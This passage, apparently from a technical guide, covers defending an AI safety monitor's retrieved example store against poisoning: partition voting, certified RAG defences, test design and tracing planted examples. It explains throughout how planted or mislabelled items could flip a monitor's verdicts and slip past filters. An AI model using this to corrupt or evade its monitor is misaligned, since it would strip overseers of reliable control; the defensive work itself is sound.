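The asymmetric rule needs a part of the store that the operator can trust. The partition-and-vote method tolerates bad items even when the operator doesn't know which ones they are. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced it as a defense against poisoned training data. The method splits the data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and returns the most common answer.

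For an example store, the software splits the stored items into five parts before any search. When a case arrives, the software searches each part separately and builds a prompt from each set of results. The same monitor gives a verdict on each of the five prompts, and the majority verdict is final. The proof still applies because it requires only that each vote depend on the case, one part of the store, and nothing else that an attacker can change.

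Adding or removing one item changes the contents of one part, so it can change at most one vote. A vote that switches sides reduces the winner's lead by two. With two possible verdicts and an odd number of parts, the majority therefore survives any

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{win}} - n_{\text{lose}}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

corrupted parts, where n counts the votes on each side and the brackets mean rounding down.

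| Vote | Lead | Corrupted parts it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4–1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3–2 | 1 | 0 |

An operator sees only the vote from a store that may already contain planted items, but can still use the bound to tell when those items could not have changed the verdict. If the vote is 5–0 and at most two parts are corrupt, at least three clean parts support the verdict, so a clean store would have produced the same one. The verdict could still be wrong, because all five parts could share a mistake in the model's own judgement.

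The guarantee holds only if each item's part depends on the item alone. Levine and Feizi ensure this with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the item into a number. If the software assigned items in order of arrival, one extra item could move every later item to a different part. Altering an item counts as one removal and one addition, so it can affect two parts. If the hash ignores the label, however, changing only an item's label leaves it in the same part, so only that part is affected.

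Nothing else may carry information between parts of the store. If a model writes rules from cases in the whole store, one bad case can influence the rules in every part, so the operator has to split the store before the model writes rules. Duplicate checks must also run within each part, or a planted item in one part could block a legitimate item from another. A monitor that stores its majority verdicts as new labels would also break the separation. The proof assumes that the same prompt always produces the same verdict, so the operator should turn off random sampling.

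The strength of the guarantee varies with the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test images with more than 500 images inserted into a simple set of handwritten digits, but with at most nine inserted into a harder set of photographs.

In practice, a vote can protect against more poisoning than the proof covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compares one small language model with a vote among 20 models trained on separate parts of the data. With 10% of all the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded between 9.1% and 48.9% of the time on the single model, depending on the target and how much randomness the output allowed. It succeeded at most 5.7% of the time on the vote. This result may not apply to an example store, where similarity search can retrieve a few planted examples from a large part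 of the store.

### Splitting by source

If the hash uses each item's text, the items from one source scatter across the store. An attacker with one account can then plant three items in three different parts and defeat even a 5–0 vote. Such a vote is guaranteed to withstand only two bad records, which is too few for a store that accepts user feedback.

If the hash uses the source's identity, everything from one account goes into the same part, so an account that plants a thousand items can still change only one vote. Two bad sources then can't overturn a 5–0 vote, however many records each contributes, but three may be able to. If the software assigns accounts to parts at random, three accounts have a 48% chance of landing in three different parts, and five accounts have a 90% chance of reaching at least three.

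An item may have more than one source. If the software splits items by the customer who supplied the label, a stranger whose email several customers forwarded could have text in several parts. The bound would then limit the influence of dishonest customers but not of dishonest strangers. An operator has to either decide which kind of source is the main threat or put all items that share any source in the same part, which could leave most of the store in a single part.

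### Why the split must come before retrieval

Searching the whole store once and dividing up the results would take less computation than searching each part separately. But items from one part could then displace items from another, so an attacker could change what a part contributes without having any items in it.

Suppose the software retrieves the five nearest examples and then groups them by source. In a clean store, they come from five sources in five different parts. An attacker with one account then plants five items that are closer to the request. The search returns only these five, which all belong to one part, so the other four parts have no examples and one bad source has changed all five prompts. If the software had split the store before searching, the planted items would have competed only with others in their own part.

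A single planted item also does more damage after a joint search, because it adds an example to one part and pushes out the fifth-nearest example, which may belong to another part. One item can then change two votes, so two items can overturn a 5–0 vote that should have withstood them.

### Dividing the votes unequally

A simple majority makes wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally hard to force, but an operator can choose another threshold. Suppose the monitor refuses whenever at least r of the five parts refuse, and all five would agree if none were corrupted. An attacker then needs to corrupt 6 − r parts to get a harmful request approved and r parts to get a harmless one refused.

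| Votes needed to refuse | Corrupted parts needed to force approval | Corrupted parts needed to force refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two numbers always add up to six, so increasing protection against missed harm reduces protection against forced refusals by the same amount. A threshold of two is a moderate version of the asymmetric rule, because it makes approvals harder to force without letting a single bad source block work.

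More elaborate voting is unlikely to help. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second round between the two most popular answers, which raised the share of guaranteed correct answers by up to 3–4% over earlier voting methods. With only "allow" and "refuse" to choose from, both rounds would have the same candidates and the same result.

### What partitioning costs

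Each part holds only about a fifth of the examples. If the store has three genuine cases about first payments to new suppliers, at least two parts have none and must rely on the zero-shot verdict or on less similar cases. A dozen examples of a new jailbreak would leave each part with two or three. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, estimate the largest workable number of parts by dividing the dataset's size by the amount of data the task needs. For an example store, that limit should probably depend on how many examples there are of the rarest important action.

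Honest corrections also take longer to work. If all five parts wrongly vote to refuse the email to the accountant, one correction can change only one vote, and the monitor will keep refusing until corrections reach three parts. Because voting makes wrong verdicts as hard to change as right ones, the store loses much of the speed that made it attractive.

Copying staff-written examples into every part would solve both problems, but the proof would then hold only if those examples were clean. A bad one, such as the false permission for the accountant, would affect all five votes, so the vote would not catch it.

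### Certified defences for retrieved documents

Related methods protect retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents that a search program puts into its prompt. A certified defence comes with a proof that a given number of bad documents can do only limited damage. None of the four studies below tested a safety monitor.

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG, a system that gives each retrieved document to the model separately and combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote, and a monitor with two verdicts would need to do the same. Without an attack, Llama 2 7B answered 79% of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly with no defence and 78% with RobustRAG. For 69% of the questions, RobustRAG's answer was certain to remain correct whatever an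 attacker wrote in one of the ten retrieved documents.

The defence therefore answered just one fewer question correctly. In a timing test with Mistral 7B, it increased the time per question only from 0.38 to 0.62 seconds, because each of the ten model calls read only one document. Larger groups of documents give the model more information for each answer but leave fewer votes. On short-answer questions, groups of three removed a seven-point loss of accuracy but weakened the guarantee.

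RobustRAG's proof depends on how many of the retrieved documents are bad, not how many bad documents are in the whole collection. This suits web search, where an attacker may struggle to get many pages into the top ten, better than an example store, where one user could plant ten cases on a narrow topic and supply every example retrieved for it.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately. A second model looks for contradictions between the answers, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers agree. The main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the retrieved documents are bad, that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, and that the number of documents is large.

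With only two possible verdicts, finding the largest consistent set is the same as taking a majority vote. The method also breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked documents, which would be risky in a monitor. A high search rank suggests that a web page is reliable, but a high rank in an example store means only that the text resembles the request, and an attacker can write examples that do.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms many small combinations of the retrieved texts, represents each as a list of numbers and chooses one close to the majority. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The paper proves a limit on how far the combined text can shift, but this does not guarantee that the answer stays the same. The method also relies on planted texts differing from genuine ones, whereas a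 mislabelled safety case may differ from a correctly labelled one only in its label.

Sharma's SMSR takes random samples instead of fixed parts. It retrieves 20 memories, draws five at random, repeats this five times and takes a majority vote on the answers. One planted memory has a 25% chance of appearing in each sample, so the chance that it appears in at least three of the five is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.25^{j}\,0.75^{5-j} \approx 0.104$$

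The attack's success rate has a proven limit, and the measured rate was 8.0%. Protection weakened quickly when the memory was smaller or contained more planted items.

| Planted items | Memories to sample from | Proven limit | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. That may be a difference of one question, since the 80 ordinary trials covered four set-ups, which would be 20 trials each if they were split evenly.

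Sharma prefers random samples because a persistent attacker could plant an item in every fixed part. But random samples are also weak against such an attacker. With three planted items among 20 memories, the proven limit is 68.4%. Fixed parts do better against one planted item because it can affect only one vote, whereas random sampling can put it in several samples. If the software splits the store by source, an attacker needs several accounts, not just several items, to reach every part.

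## Testing a protected monitor and counting the cost

Even with a proof that two bad sources cannot overturn a 5–0 vote, an operator has to measure how often the vote is 5–0 and how many harmless requests the monitor refuses. Both depend on the model, the store and the traffic. The test described here combines methods from several studies, most of them on task agents or general language models. No one seems to have published a run of the whole test on a safety monitor.

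### Test cases that never enter the store

The operator needs a fixed test set of harmful and harmless cases that have reliable labels and never enter the store. Otherwise the monitor can score well by retrieving a test case and copying its label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, froze the memory of task agents and tested them on the tasks they had learned from and on a separate set. Keeping only the lessons that people had verified helped the agents redo the original tasks in all five set-ups. In four of those set-ups, however, agents with verified lessons did no better on the separate tasks than agents with no lessons.

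One event can produce a complaint, an appeal and several similar requests, so removing exact copies is not enough to keep the test set separate from the store. Everything from one event should go into one or the other. The store should stay frozen during the test, and the results should never be added to it. The test set has to stay private, because an attacker who could read it could limit planted items to topics it does not cover.

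A fixed test set gradually stops resembling the traffic. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed language-model systems, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one.

### Four versions of the store

The operator runs every test case on a copy of the system under four conditions that differ only in the store. Suppose the office monitor's store holds 10,000 items.

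| Condition | Contents of the store | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Nothing | The monitor's own judgement |
| Clean store | Items that staff have checked | The benefit of the examples |
| Random corruption | 50 wrong labels spread across all topics | The effect of scattered mistakes |
| One-topic corruption | 50 wrong labels on a single topic | The effect of a concentrated attack |

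Both corrupted stores contain the same number of wrong labels, so any difference in results comes from where those labels are. The one-topic condition needs a version that favours "allow" and another that favours "refuse", and the operator should repeat it for every topic where a mistake would be serious. Wrong labels are a fairly mild attack, and carefully altered text could do more damage, as it did in the ICLPoison experiments.

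The operator should also run the clean condition twice, which Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a null test. Because the model is unchanged, any difference between the two samples should be noise, and its size indicates how much of any other gap could be noise too.

### Following the planted items

The missed-harm rate and the false refusal rate measure the damage but don't show how it happened. The operator therefore also needs to record the share of test cases in which at least one planted item is retrieved, and the share of retrieved planted items that a filter removes before the monitor reads them. The operator should also report the share of honest items that the filter removes. Each rate needs a stated denominator, since the retrieval figure for Membrane was hard to interpret without one.

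In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory, about 1.2% of its contents, and asked 120 questions. A screening program that was good at catching hidden instructions rejected none of the 360. The system's other defence ranked memories by both similarity and trust, which penalised anything from an untrusted channel.

| Memory | Correct answers | Planted share of retrieved memories | Planted item ranked first |
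|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, no trust penalty | 30.0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, small penalty | 31.7% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, large penalty | 47.5% | 8.8% | 2% |

The small penalty was the system's default setting, and it made no detectable difference. An untrusted item outranks a trusted one when its advantage in similarity, Δs, satisfies

$$w_s\,\Delta s > w_t\,\Delta\tau$$

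where Δτ is the gap in trust and the two w's are the weights on similarity and trust. With a trust gap of 0.7 and default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, an advantage of 0.175 was enough. The planted statements had an advantage of 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions.

The large penalty fails when the honest information also comes from an untrusted channel, though it otherwise looks like a partial success. Karunanidhi tested this with no planted items. Accuracy was 85.8% without the penalty and 4.2% with it, because the system no longer retrieved any of the memories that contained the answers. A test of a protected monitor therefore also needs to include honest corrections that arrive through an untrusted channel.

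*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memories, helps to locate the point where a defence works. It sorts each planted case by whether the system blocked the item at writing, stored it but did not retrieve it, retrieved it without effect, or retrieved it and gave the wrong answer because of it. To establish the cause, it removes the planted item and runs the case again. If the harm comes from several items that look innocent separately, it treats them as a set.

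### Reading the results

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The clean store does no better than no examples | The store is not helping, and the monitor may resist poisoning only because it ignores its examples |
| Random corruption does little damage and one-topic corruption does a lot | The monitor tolerates scattered errors, but a small cluster can mislead it |
| Neither does damage, and the monitor rarely retrieved planted items | The planted items hardly took part, so their effect remains unknown |
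| Neither does damage, although planted items often reached the prompt | The model's prior or the honest examples outweighed them |
| Neither does damage, and a filter removed most planted items | The protection depends on the filter, which may also remove honest items |
| A corrupted store does worse than no examples | On the affected cases, the monitor would do better without its store |

These readings apply separately to missed harm and false refusals, which moved very differently in the poisoning test on Membrane.

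If the live monitor stores its own verdicts, a test with a frozen store will miss errors that carry over from stored verdicts into later ones. A second test can let the store update on a separate stream of cases, then freeze it for scoring. *MemoryDojo* distinguishes retrieval of the original planted entry from the appearance of poison in new or rewritten entries. Counting the poisoned new and rewritten entries shows whether the errors are spreading.

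### Damage on a single topic

Suppose first payments to new suppliers make up 2% of the office monitor's harmless traffic. With a clean store, the monitor refuses 5% of harmless requests on every topic. Planted items then raise the rate to 80% for supplier payments and change nothing else. The overall false refusal rate becomes

$$0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.065$$

The total rises only from 5% to 6.5%, while the firm can no longer make four out of five legitimate first payments. An overall figure can obscure missed harm in the same way if the planted items favour "allow" on a rare kind of request.

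Researchers knew about this problem before example stores existed. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) described attacks on training data that make a model fail on one naturally occurring group of cases, and called them "extremely stealthy". Kaplan found a similar effect without an attacker. In a preliminary test of fine-tuned models, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

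Each topic also needs its own baseline. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety monitors against Instagram's rules and found an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A low score on a difficult topic is therefore a sign of poisoning only if it is lower than the monitor's score on the same topic with a clean store.

The operator should choose the topics before seeing any results and include rare actions with serious consequences as well as common requests. It also makes sense to break the results down by customer or user group. Abbas and colleagues argue that a limit on serious failures should hold for each affected group, since a system can meet the limit on average while one group suffers many more failures.

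### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the operator wants to tell a missed-harm rate of 2% from one of 5%. A common standard is to accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation for language-model tests. For two separate samples of harmful cases, the number needed in each is

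$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With rates of 0.02 and 0.05,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196+0.0475)}{0.03^2} \approx 585$$

Running the same cases under both conditions takes fewer, because it removes the differences in difficulty between two samples. Let b be the share of cases that the monitor catches with the clean store and misses with the corrupted one, and let c be the share that move the other way. Then

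$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,b+c-(b-c)^2\,]}{(b-c)^2}$$

If b is 3.5% and c is 0.5%, the missed-harm rate still rises by three points, but the test needs only about 341 cases. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired one. Kotawala also warns that users of several popular calculators can end up with half the correct number of cases if they adjust an unpaired result by hand.

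When few verdicts change, an exact McNemar test is safer than these approximations. It uses only the cases whose verdict changed and tests whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain. Even if every change goes in the same direction, at least six verdicts have to change for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

In the supplier-payment example, testing the affected topic directly takes far fewer cases than measuring the overall false-refusal rate. Detecting the rise in that rate from 5% to 6.5% would take about 3,800 harmless cases per condition with separate samples. Using the same cases in both conditions would reduce this to about 515, assuming no false refusals become approvals, and only about ten of those cases would concern supplier payments. An operator who tested ten supplier payments would detect the damage about nine times in ten.

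However, an operator who tests 20 topics at a 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 20 corrects for this but raises the number of cases needed per topic from 585 to about 1,110. Large effects can still be detected with far fewer cases.

All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. A test set of 585 rewordings of ten attacks is closer to ten independent cases than to 585. Miller found that allowing for related questions could triple the margin of error, and making up for that takes nine times as many cases.

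A measured missed-harm rate of zero also has a margin of error. If the monitor misses none of 585 independent harmful cases, the true rate could still be about 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

### Tracking disagreement in live use

Live traffic has no immediate labels, but the operator can still compare the monitor's verdicts with its zero-shot verdicts on a sample of requests. In the earlier notation, the disagreement rate is

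$$D = \Pr\bigl[\,G(x \mid R_k(x,M)) \ne G(x \mid \varnothing)\,\bigr]$$

where ∅ means an empty set of examples. Some disagreement is healthy, since a store that never changed a verdict would be useless. Abbas and colleagues propose a similar measure for comparing two versions of a system, and they treat a change as a reason to inspect the affected requests rather than as a failure.

For each topic, the operator should count changes from "refuse" to "allow" separately from changes the other way. A fall in disagreement between the monitor's verdicts with and without its stored examples can matter as much as a rise. If an honest example had been correcting a mistake the monitor makes without examples, a planted one could restore the mistake and make the two verdicts agree again.

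A cumulative sum can detect a small but lasting rise. For each sampled request, let x be 1 if the verdicts disagree and 0 if they agree, and update

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - r)$$

Here r is slightly above the normal disagreement rate. If the normal rate is 4% and r is 6%, the sum usually stays near zero. If disagreement rises to 10%, the sum grows by about four every hundred requests, so an alarm set at eight would sound after roughly 200 requests. The operator should set the alarm level using ordinary traffic from a period when the store was clean.

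In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used sums like this to watch a safety classifier without labels. They tracked how likely each verdict was to be wrong, as estimated from the classifier's internal state, rather than disagreement. They watched "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately because harm that gets through does not raise the number of blocked requests. Their system detected all ten simulated waves of new harmful requests, but the median wave made up 11.5% of traffic by the first alarm. A cluster of planted items on a topic with 2% of traffic could stay below that level, which is another reason to track topics separately. The simulation changed the incoming requests but did not alter a store of examples.

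### Innocent reasons for a rise

Disagreement can rise because reviewers have added good examples, the firm has changed a rule, or a new customer sends unfamiliar requests. The model may also have changed, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, as Kaplan notes. A change to the reasoning setting matters too. Kaplan found that a fine-tuned model's altered behaviour could stay almost hidden when it reasoned before answering and appear when reasoning was switched off.

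A new embedding model can change which examples the monitor retrieves, even if nobody has edited the stored examples. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of classifiers that work directly on embeddings, found that they could fail after shifts of only 1% to 2%. In one example, average confidence stayed at 70% to 75% while balanced accuracy was 50% to 55%, close to guessing. A monitor that uses embeddings only for retrieval may be less fragile, but its average confidence would be just as poor a warning of failure.

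Replaying a fixed set of cases helps to separate these causes:

- If the verdicts without examples have changed, the model or its instructions probably changed.
- If those verdicts are the same but the retrieved items differ, the store or the embedding model changed.
- If the fixed cases give the same results as before, the live traffic probably changed.

The last result does not rule out poisoning on a topic that the fixed set lacks. Sangfor's system, described by Ming and colleagues, offers a way to find such topics. It measures how far each request lies from its ten nearest training examples and groups the most unusual requests. Staff review each group of at least 30 and decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. An operator could apply the same method to a monitor's store, though it would miss serious requests too rare to form a group of 30.

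### What memory defences cost in ordinary use

Most of a monitor's traffic involves no attack, so the problems a defence causes in ordinary use can matter more than how well it performs under attack. A false-alarm rate measured during attacks can be misleading. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) revisits a detector whose false-alarm rate had been measured on attack sessions that a defence had stopped. On ordinary sessions, the detector flagged agents for recalling something from memory and then sending a message, which is normal work.

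In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of four defences with no attacker present. An agent read the first 150 turns of each of five long conversations, stored memories and answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran each condition three times and kept the model, memory software and questions the same.

Sanitisation searched each turn for known attack phrases, and the provenance check blocked turns that did not come from the user. For anomaly detection, a language model judged whether each turn was suspicious before the agent stored anything from it. The reranker used a model to judge whether each retrieved memory could be trusted, and dropped untrusted memories instead of reordering them. A final condition combined all four defences. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

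| Defence | Change in accuracy | 95% interval | Added tokens | Items blocked or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | Includes zero | 0% | None |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | Includes zero | 0% | None |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of retrieved memories |

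No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gains as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes the memories the agent extracts afterwards. Accuracy on one conversation also moved by 9.1 points under the provenance check, even though the check never blocked anything.

Most of the reranker's mistakes also did not show up in its accuracy score. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An audit of a sample of 50 dropped memories found a good reason for dropping only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of those drops coincided with a right answer becoming wrong. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, so it could often answer correctly without one of them. A monitor that reads two or three examples loses a larger share of them when one is dropped, and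 the only example about a particular accountant may have no substitute.

An earlier version of the study reported a 4.4-point loss from the reranker, but it ran the reranker condition on a different model from the baseline. Changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 points of the loss, and the remaining 1.5 points could not be distinguished from zero. The earlier code also treated a failed safety check as a pass. Anyone testing a monitor should therefore log which model produced each verdict and count failed calls, since both faults produce believable results.

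Stronger defences may have larger drawbacks than these filters. The provenance check could not have blocked anything, because the conversations did not record where each turn came from. Bhowmik also cites a test of defences against planted instructions in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. Some defences that protect stored examples also use far more computation than the filters. The asymmetric rule needs two verdicts for each request, and a five-part vote needs five. Membrane, which makes two model calls, used 6,895 tokens per request in tests by Choi and colleagues, mostly to read the retrieved cells.

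### Choices for the deployer

Someone has to decide how many wrong refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful approval. The measurements cannot determine that number, and it should differ between actions. Someone also has to weigh the benefit of a longer quarantine for new examples against the known mistakes that the monitor keeps making during it.

The same staff have to review every alarm. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day and holds 1% of them for review, the reviewers have 100 cases to read each day. A less sensitive alarm reduces that work but lets an attack run longer. The deployer also has to choose how closely the monitor follows its stored examples, because following them more closely gives planted examples more influence as well as honest ones.

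Abbas and colleagues suggest putting a price on failures such as wasted staff time, and setting fixed limits for severe harms that have no defensible price. A system that exceeded one of those limits would be unacceptable even if it were cheaper or more convenient. Their framework is conceptual, with no experiment, but it prevents a large saving on routine requests from offsetting a serious leak. They also point out that operators have an incentive to set loose limits. At a minimum, they want the operator to publish the limits and the reasons for them, so that the people who bear the risk can object.

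## Finding and removing bad examples

Suppose the office monitor allows an email of customer records to the accountant, and a manager then points out that the accountant's contract ended last month. The false permission in the store is the likely cause, but the operator has to check, because the monitor might have allowed the email without it. If the permission did cause the verdict, deleting it may still leave rules and labels that were derived from it.

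### Tracing a verdict to its examples

The software should log the exact text and order of the examples in the prompt for every verdict, along with the versions of the model and its instructions, so that the operator can trace a verdict back to its examples. Without that log, the operator can only repeat the search, which may return different examples if the store has changed since the verdict.

The operator then reruns the monitor on the logged prompt, once in full and once without each example. Let p(S) be the probability of "allow" when the prompt contains the set of examples S. The effect of example i is

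$$e_i = p(S) - p(S \setminus \{i\})$$

With four examples, this takes five runs. The example with the largest effect pushed the monitor most towards approval, but its label may be correct, since good examples should change verdicts too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that an item can influence a decision without being evidence for it. A person therefore has to check the highest-ranked examples against the original records. Wang and colleagues also found that few agent systems report any protection against log tampering. Anyone who can edit the log can hide a planted example from the trace.

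Gao and colleagues tested two ways to leave an example out. The first removes it from the logged prompt, which measures that example's effect. The second deletes it from the store and searches again, which shows what the monitor would do after a real deletion. If an attacker planted more items than the prompt can hold, the new search may bring in another planted item, in which case the verdict will stay wrong.

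### When two planted items back each other up

Removing one example at a time can fail even without a new search. Suppose the prompt contains planted examples A and B, both labelled "allow", and a genuine example C labelled "refuse". Either planted example is enough to make the monitor approve the email.

| Examples in the prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | Allow |
| B and C | Allow |
| A and C | Allow |
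| A and B | Allow |
| C only | Refuse |

Removing any one of the three examples leaves the verdict at "allow", so each appears to have no effect. Only removing A and B together changes the verdict and reveals the problem.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by measuring an example's average effect over every possible order of adding the examples. For n examples,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

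where N is the full set of examples and v(S) is 1 if the monitor allows the email after reading S and 0 if it refuses. Whichever of A and B comes first changes the verdict, and each comes first in three of the six orders. Both therefore have a value of 0.5, while C has a value of 0.

An exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the examples: 16 runs for four examples and 256 for eight. That is feasible for one serious verdict but not for a whole store, so researchers estimate the values of stored examples from random samples.

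### How well DemoShapley finds wrong labels

*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a pool of demonstrations. The method picks a few at random, adds them to the prompt one by one and records how each addition changes accuracy on a labelled set of cases. It repeats this many times and averages the changes for each demonstration. Those with the lowest averages are suspected of being bad.

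To test it, Xie and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10 of 100 demonstrations and counted how many of the 10 appeared among the 20 lowest-ranked. Picking 20 at random would find two on average. The two tasks were recognising toxic text and predicting people's income level in the Adult dataset. CondAcc, a simpler method, scores a demonstration by the average accuracy of the prompts containing it.

| Method | Toxic text, GPT-3.5 | Toxic text, GPT-J | Income, GPT-3.5 | Income, GPT-J |
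|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemoShapley | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Removing one at a time | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| CondAcc | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

DemoShapley did best on toxic text. On the income data, it found fewer wrong labels and no longer beat CondAcc. A variant that gives more weight to short prompts found six wrong labels on toxic text and five on the income data with both models. These differences are only one or two labels, and both models are old.

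Xie and colleagues suggest that a wrong toxicity label contradicts what the model already knows, whereas a wrong income label is merely unusual. If so, the method will be weakest on a firm's private rules, where planted labels do the most damage. Even at its best, it missed three of the ten wrong labels and flagged 13 correctly labelled demonstrations for review. The method also measures accuracy on a fixed set of cases, so it could miss a planted example that concerns a topic outside that set or relies on a hidden cue.

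### Adding a check for contradictions

Defenders can also combine a rerun with other evidence. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked two agents with MINJA, the attack that needs only a user account. Planted items made up 15% or 20% of each store. The researchers then ranked the stored memories by two scores. One measured how much removing a memory reduced the harm when the agent ran again, and the other measured how strongly the memory contradicted similar ones.

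Before the audit, the attack succeeded 50% to 83% of the time. Removing the memories with the worst rerun scores lowered the success rate to between 28% and 48%. Combining both scores lowered it to zero in five of six tests and to 10% in the other. But that result depended on giving the rerun score a weight of 0.6. At 0.4 or 0.8, the attack still succeeded 19% to 40% of the time, and an operator facing a real attack could not know the best weight in advance.

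The method stopped working once planted items made up about a quarter of the store. At that level, the attack on the shopping agent succeeded at least 80% of the time even after the audit, so the audit had achieved nothing. The planted items now supported each other, as A and B do, and no longer contradicted their neighbours. Tan and colleagues recommend restoring an earlier version of the store in such cases. In a large store, planted items could make up more than a quarter of the examples near one narrow topic while remaining a tiny share of the whole.

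### Why deleting the record is not enough

Deleting a known bad item may not be enough. A model may already have used it to write a rule or summary, another user may have submitted a near-copy, and the monitor may have stored later verdicts that relied on it. There can be a lot of derived material. In one test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleted text can also remain in index files and backups, where it is harmless unless someone restores it.

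*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured what information survives after its source message is deleted. The researchers told an agent a secret code, let the software build a summary and then deleted the original message. When asked one question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the full code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 built from unfamiliar templates. Agents that had never received the code never produced it. The summary copied its sources word for word, so the experiment doesn't show how much would survive in a rule a model wrote in its own words.

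A second experiment stored only the separate parts of each code and the rule for joining them. Three models still rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases. A planted permission could survive in the same way if one stored item listed the accountant as a trusted partner and another allowed trusted partners to receive customer records.

Asking an agent to clean its own memory is unreliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned agents in 24 set-ups and then asked them to repair the damage. On average, the agents removed the bad content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required good memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and the same memory system, one agent framework did both in 93% of cases and another in 24%.

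Deleting by recorded source is more dependable. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) used his own benchmark to compare seven ways of cleaning a poisoned store, scoring each from 0 to 1 on how well it removed bad items, kept good ones and prevented the bad ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while scanning for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method short of wiping the store could remove a bad instruction embedded in a genuine memory from a trusted source, so Munirathinam's tool sends those cases to a person. Source records would not have helped with the accountant either, since that permission came from a trusted reviewer.

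### Revoked records that still decide

Some systems mark an old record as revoked instead of deleting it, which preserves the history for audits. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems treat such records as revoked. Each memory store held a revoked policy that permitted a harmful action, such as exporting personal data, and a newer policy that forbade it. Nine models then chose an action in nine scenarios, with ten trials each.

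The researchers first wrote the records directly, marking the old one as revoked where the system allowed it. In a separate test, they gave the system ordinary text saying that the policy had changed and checked whether the system recorded the revocation itself.

| System | Revoked record, written directly | Unsafe actions | Revocations recorded from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned, ranked first | 44.2% | 4 of 9 |
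| mem0, set to return expired records | Returned, ranked first | 42.1% | 0 of 9 |
| mem0, default setting | Withheld | 0% | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Deleted | 0% | 0 of 9 |
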